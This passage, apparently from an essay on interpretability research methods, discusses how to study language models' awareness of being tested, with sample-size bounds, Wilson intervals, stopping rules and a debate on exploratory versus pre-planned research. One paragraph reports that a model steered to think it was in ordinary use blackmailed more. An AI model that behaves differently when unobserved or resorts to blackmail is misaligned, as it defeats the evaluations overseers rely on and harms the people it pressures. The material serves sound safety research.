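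Even a perfect record over a few families proves less than it seems to. Suppose researchers find a circuit in five out of five model families. If the circuit is absent from a proportion *f* of all families, and the five are an independent random sample, the chance of finding it in every one is (1 − *f*)⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

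So the circuit could be missing from up to about 45% of families. The bound is higher if the families are not independent, and they rarely are, since developers use much of the same public text and copy one another's designs. If the five families counted as only three independent ones, the bound would be 63%. To bring it below 10%, researchers would need to test 29 independent families and find the circuit in all of them.

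### Twenty behaviours drawn at random

Success in explaining evaluation awareness would not show how well the same methods explain other behaviours. To find out, the researchers could list ways a model adjusts to its situation, such as writing more simply for a child or treating a request as fiction, and pick 20 at random. The list should come from real conversations, not from what the researchers think they can explain. They should decide beforehand what counts as an explanation and how long to spend on each behaviour, and they must not swap hard behaviours for easier ones.

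Suppose they explain 5 of the 20. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true proportion that suits small samples. With *p* = 0.25, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.346 ± 0.213) / 1.192,

or about 11% and 47%. Twenty behaviours are therefore enough to show that the method fails on more than half of the list, but not whether it works on one behaviour in nine or nearly one in two. With 50 successes out of 200, the range would narrow to between 20% and 31%. Nobody can calculate such a range for Anthropic's estimate of a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did not rest on a random sample.

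Sampling behaviours from the open-weight model mainly takes time. The toy model has no other natural behaviours to sample, only other rules for combining the cues, and we could learn nothing about language models from a sample of those. Anthropic could sample behaviours from the way people use Mythos, but outsiders could not use the model's activations to explain any of them.

### When to stop, and where to start

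The result that would end the project differs for each network. The toy model would be of little use if ten retrained copies each merged the cues differently. Work on the open-weight model should stop if the supposed signal does not differ between tests and ordinary requests in the same format. On Mythos, Anthropic should drop the claim about behaviour if subtracting the signal has no more effect than subtracting a random direction.

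Each stopping rule should lead researchers to drop only the claim it tests. If Heidari and colleagues had abandoned their probes because the readings did not predict what models wrote, they would have missed the effect of steering. The DeepMind team also sets a time limit. It aims for a promising sign within two weeks and recommends extending an exploratory project at most once if it has not led to a proxy task.

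These answers suggest that someone outside Anthropic should start with open-weight models. The specially trained Qwen can show whether a detector works at all, and Olmo 3 can then show whether the signal exists in a model that nobody trained to reveal it. The toy model is worth building only if the experiments raise a specific question about how cues combine. Anthropic's researchers have less reason to start with a substitute, but they could also use Qwen to check their detectors, because the right answers for Mythos aren't known.

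### Does fixing the tests prevent discoveries?

Some researchers think this much planning would hold them back. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argues that curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that nobody can predict what the greatest ones will be useful for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their theories around effects they could not foresee. On a smaller scale, Young was looking for something else when he discovered the squid's giant axons, as was Morgan when he discovered the fly's value for genetics.

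Evaluation awareness is an example. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's group began steering Sonnet 4.5 because they wondered what would happen if they pushed it towards thinking that it was in ordinary use. The steered model blackmailed more. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not increase blackmail, so a project that aimed only to remove the mentions could have ended too early. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the work.

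The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks most interpretability researchers already lean too far that way. It also points out that Lindsey's group is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting. A student working on GPT-2 small is much less likely to find something interesting.

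The objection holds while the researcher is still searching for an idea, because a fixed test may rule out whatever they did not expect. It is much weaker once there is a claim to check. Lindsey's group could explore Sonnet freely, choose a direction, and only then fix a test on prompts they had not used to choose it. If the researcher does not yet know what to look for, the steps about claims, transfer and stopping therefore belong after a period of exploration. The random sample of behaviours can come first, since it may also turn up something unexpected.
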